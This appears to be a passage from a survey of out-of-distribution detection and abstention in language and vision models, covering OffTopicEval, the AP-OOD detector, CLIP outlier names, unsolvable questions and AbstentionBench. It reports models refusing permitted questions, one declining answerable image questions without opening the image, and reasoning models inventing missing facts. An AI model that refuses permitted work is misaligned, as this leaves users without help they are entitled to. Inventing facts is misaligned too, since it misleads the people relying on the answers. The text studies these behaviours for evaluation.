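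A longer list of in-scope intents may make out-of-scope intents harder to detect. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) tested language models on conversations between several people and found that all of them detected out-of-scope intents better when the list was shorter.

### Boundaries written in a prompt

Many current assistants have no list of intents. The developer describes the assistant's purpose in a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote 21 such prompts, each with a role, permitted and forbidden behaviour, and a standard reply for off-topic requests. They gave each assistant 50 questions within its purpose and 3,351 factual questions from a general knowledge test. The table shows results for five of the 20 open-weight models they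 tested, whose parameters anyone can download.

| Model | Permitted questions accepted (English) | Off-topic questions refused (English) | Off-topic questions refused (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7% | 94.2% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

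Mistral refused nearly every off-topic question, but also more than a quarter of the permitted ones. Gemma's refusals fell by almost half in Chinese, although translating a question does not change whether it is off-topic. The unfamiliar form may have made the rule about permitted use less effective.

The off-topic questions were multiple-choice exam questions, which look nothing like a customer's message and so resemble the "far" sets in image benchmarks. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers reworded off-topic questions to look relevant to the assistant's purpose. Restating the instructions helped, and Lei and colleagues report a gain of 41% for Llama-3.3. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

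### Detecting unfamiliar text with AP-OOD

Software that summarises or translates text usually has no classifier whose logits a detector could use. But it computes an embedding, a list of numbers, for each token (a word or part of a word). An older detector averages a text's embeddings and measures the Mahalanobis distance between this average and the training average.

Averaging can hide an anomaly. Suppose every normal text has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an outside text has (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both texts average (0, 0), so the distance cannot separate them. AP-OOD, the detector that Hofmann and colleagues propose, replaces the plain average with attention pooling, which gives some tokens more weight than others. In its basic form, it works as follows:

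1. For a learned direction w, give each token embedding z_s a weight that grows with its dot product with w: a_s = exp(β w·z_s) / Σ exp(β w·z_t).
2. Use these weights to average the dot products: q(Z, w) = Σ a_s (w·z_s).
3. Calculate the same quantity for all the tokens in the training texts together.
4. Square the difference and add up the results for M directions:

d²(Z) = Σ (q(Z, w_j) − q(training texts, w_j))²

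A large d² indicates an unusual text. In the example, let w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The normal text's tokens have dot products of 2 and −2 with w, so their weights are 0.982 and 0.018, and q is 1.93. The training texts give the same value, so the normal text's d² is 0. Both tokens of the outside text have a dot product of 0, so q is 0 and d² is about 3.7. With β = 0, every token would get the same weight, and with as many directions as embedding dimensions, the method would reduce to the Mahalanobis distance.

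Training adjusts the directions to make d² small for normal texts. Setting every w to zero would achieve that trivially, so the training loss also includes a term, −Σ log‖w_j‖², that penalises short vectors. This training does not change the summariser or translator. If developers have examples of outside texts, they can train the detector to give those a large d².

The main test used a program that summarises BBC news articles. The table gives each detector's FPR@95, the share of outside texts it accepted. The detectors used embeddings of the input text and were trained without outside examples. Deep SVDD is a neural-network version of Tax and Duin's sphere.

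| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit posts | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 92.2% | 64.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 99.4% | 88.5% | 51.3% | 3.1% |
| Deep SVDD | 74.2% | 36.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| AP-OOD | 12.9% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The largest improvement was on the texts most like BBC articles. The program could in principle summarise these texts, so they are unrepresented inputs, and AP-OOD detects that they are unfamiliar rather than that they have no right answer. An alarm can still be useful, because a summariser may fail on unfamiliar texts. Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with a notice about image copyright.

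AP-OOD did less well on English-to-French translation. Using embeddings of the output, it accepted 70.4% of outside texts on average, including 88% of legal ones. The best older score, perplexity, accepted 77.1%. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own output. Perplexity worked poorly for summaries, and Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because an article has many good summaries, so even a normal one can have a low probability. In a smaller test on recordings of machines, AP-OOD accepted 22.4% of those from unfamiliar machines, compared with 36.4% for the largest softmax share.

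These models are much smaller than current chat models, and Hofmann and colleagues leave large language models to future work. A bank with access to its model's embeddings could in principle train the detector on past customer questions without knowing the language model's training data. The bank's own use of the model would then be the reference. The detector still could not recognise a familiar-sounding question that has no answer.

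### Comparing images with class names

Vision-language models such as CLIP also let users define the in-distribution classes by naming them. CLIP converts an image and each class name into vectors and measures the cosine similarity between the image's vector and each name's vector, which is higher when the two point in similar directions. A simple detector applies the softmax to these similarities and flags the image as out-of-distribution if the largest resulting value is low.

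Users can improve on this by adding names of things that should not be there. A method called EOE asks a language model to suggest such names, then scores the image as

S(x) = largest share among the class names − β × largest share among the outlier names

An input with a low score counts as anomalous. Suppose the class names are "stop sign" and "speed limit" and the outlier names are "kitchen" and "billboard". A kitchen photograph has similarities of 0.20, 0.18, 0.30 and 0.15 with these names, which give shares of 0.248, 0.243, 0.274 and 0.236. With β = 0.25, its score is 0.248 − 0.25 × 0.274 = 0.179. A photograph of a stop sign with similarities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.18 scores 0.213. As with the stand-in distributions in likelihood ratios, the method depends on choosing outliers that resemble the real ones.

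Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, generate the outlier names with LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images. To find near outliers, they give it a typical picture of each class and prompt it for things that look similar. In their example, the names for a husky include grey wolf and red panda. The same method produced names too close to the original classes to serve as far outliers, so they use a language model to name a distant category, an image generator to draw it, and LLaVA to generate more names from the drawing.

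On two small groups of similar ImageNet classes, their method had an average FPR@95 of 4.5%, compared with 6.7% for EOE. Supplying the true names of the outside classes lowered it to 0.2%, so most of the remaining errors came from not having the right names. With all thousand ImageNet classes, their method still accepted 57% to 60% of far-outside images, less than one percentage point better than EOE, probably because a list of a thousand names contains something similar to almost any photograph.

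### Unsolvable visual questions

A model that answers questions about images can receive a question that makes no sense for the picture. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe recognising such questions as an extension of OOD detection. They altered multiple-choice questions by removing the right option, swapping in options from an unrelated question, or swapping in an unrelated image. They checked the results by hand and kept 2,095 questions.

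A model that always declined would score perfectly on the altered questions, so they also measured dual accuracy, which gives credit only when the model answers the original question correctly and declines the altered one. The table shows dual accuracy for two models of the time, with and without an instruction to choose "none of the above" or to report that the image is irrelevant.

| Alteration | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5, instructed | GPT-4V | GPT-4V, instructed |
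|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right option missing | 0.6% | 37.1% | 49.0% | 56.1% |
| Unrelated options | 7.0% | 52.1% | 61.2% | 60.7% |
| Unrelated image | 0.0% | 31.7% | 62.4% | 57.9% |

LLaVA-1.5 answered 69% to 74% of the original questions correctly, so its near-zero scores do not mean that it is generally unable to understand the images. The instruction greatly raised LLaVA-1.5's scores but slightly lowered GPT-4V's for two of the alterations. It also changes the task, because once "none of the above" is an option, the altered question has a right answer, much as "not a moth" gives a beetle a correct label.

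A multiple-choice question may have an answer even when the right option is missing. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models on 194 such questions from Arctic science. Each question appears once with the right option and once with a wrong option in its place, and the model can abstain in both versions. Comparing a model's responses to the two versions distinguishes a model that abstains too readily from one that picks a wrong option.

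### Questions that no option could fix

Other questions have no definite answer in any format. For example, an owner may ask how much medicine to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. They cover unknown answers, false premises, possibly outdated information, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intentions. The researchers created some of the questions by deleting the facts from mathematics and science problems and leaving only the final question.

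The benchmark counts a response as abstention if it expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out what is wrong with the question. Another language model judged the responses, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The benchmark focuses on uncertainty rather than policy-based refusals. *OffTopicEval* focuses on those refusals and uses factual questions that have answers, so a refusal is more likely to reflect the limits on permitted use than uncertainty.

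Models recognised well-known open questions almost perfectly but hardly ever abstained on medical cases with missing details. Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to abstention. Training models to reason step by step made them worse at it, lowering abstention by 24% on average for the two models that Kirichenko and colleagues compared with their originals. Abstention fell even in mathematics, where the reasoning models were more accurate on ordinary problems, and these models often invented the missing facts.

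The models' written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt before a confident final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found internal signs that reasoning models could tell solvable from unsolvable problems but failed to act on the difference. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding only correct answers teaches models to always give a definite answer. If so, a different reward should help, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports such an improvement in its title. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to decline and explain what is missing, which would be more useful to a user than a bare refusal.

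### Abstention in models of 2026

AbstentionBench tested models such as GPT-4o and o1, which newer models have since replaced. *SAGE-QA* (2026) used SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about short passages, and found that leading models answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the questions that could not be answered from the passage. Open-weight models without extra training answered 29% to 51% of them.

*EarthRecord* (2026) tested models that use software tools to answer questions about satellite images. Twelve questions lacked the evidence needed for an answer, and each model attempted them three times, for 36 runs per model. The last column shows how often the models also declined answerable questions that required recognising something in the images.

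| Model | Runs declined without enough evidence (of 36) | Answerable recognition questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0% |

Twelve questions are too few to rank the top models, but the last column separates them clearly. GPT-6 Astra usually declined the recognition questions after about two tool calls, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of them on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.
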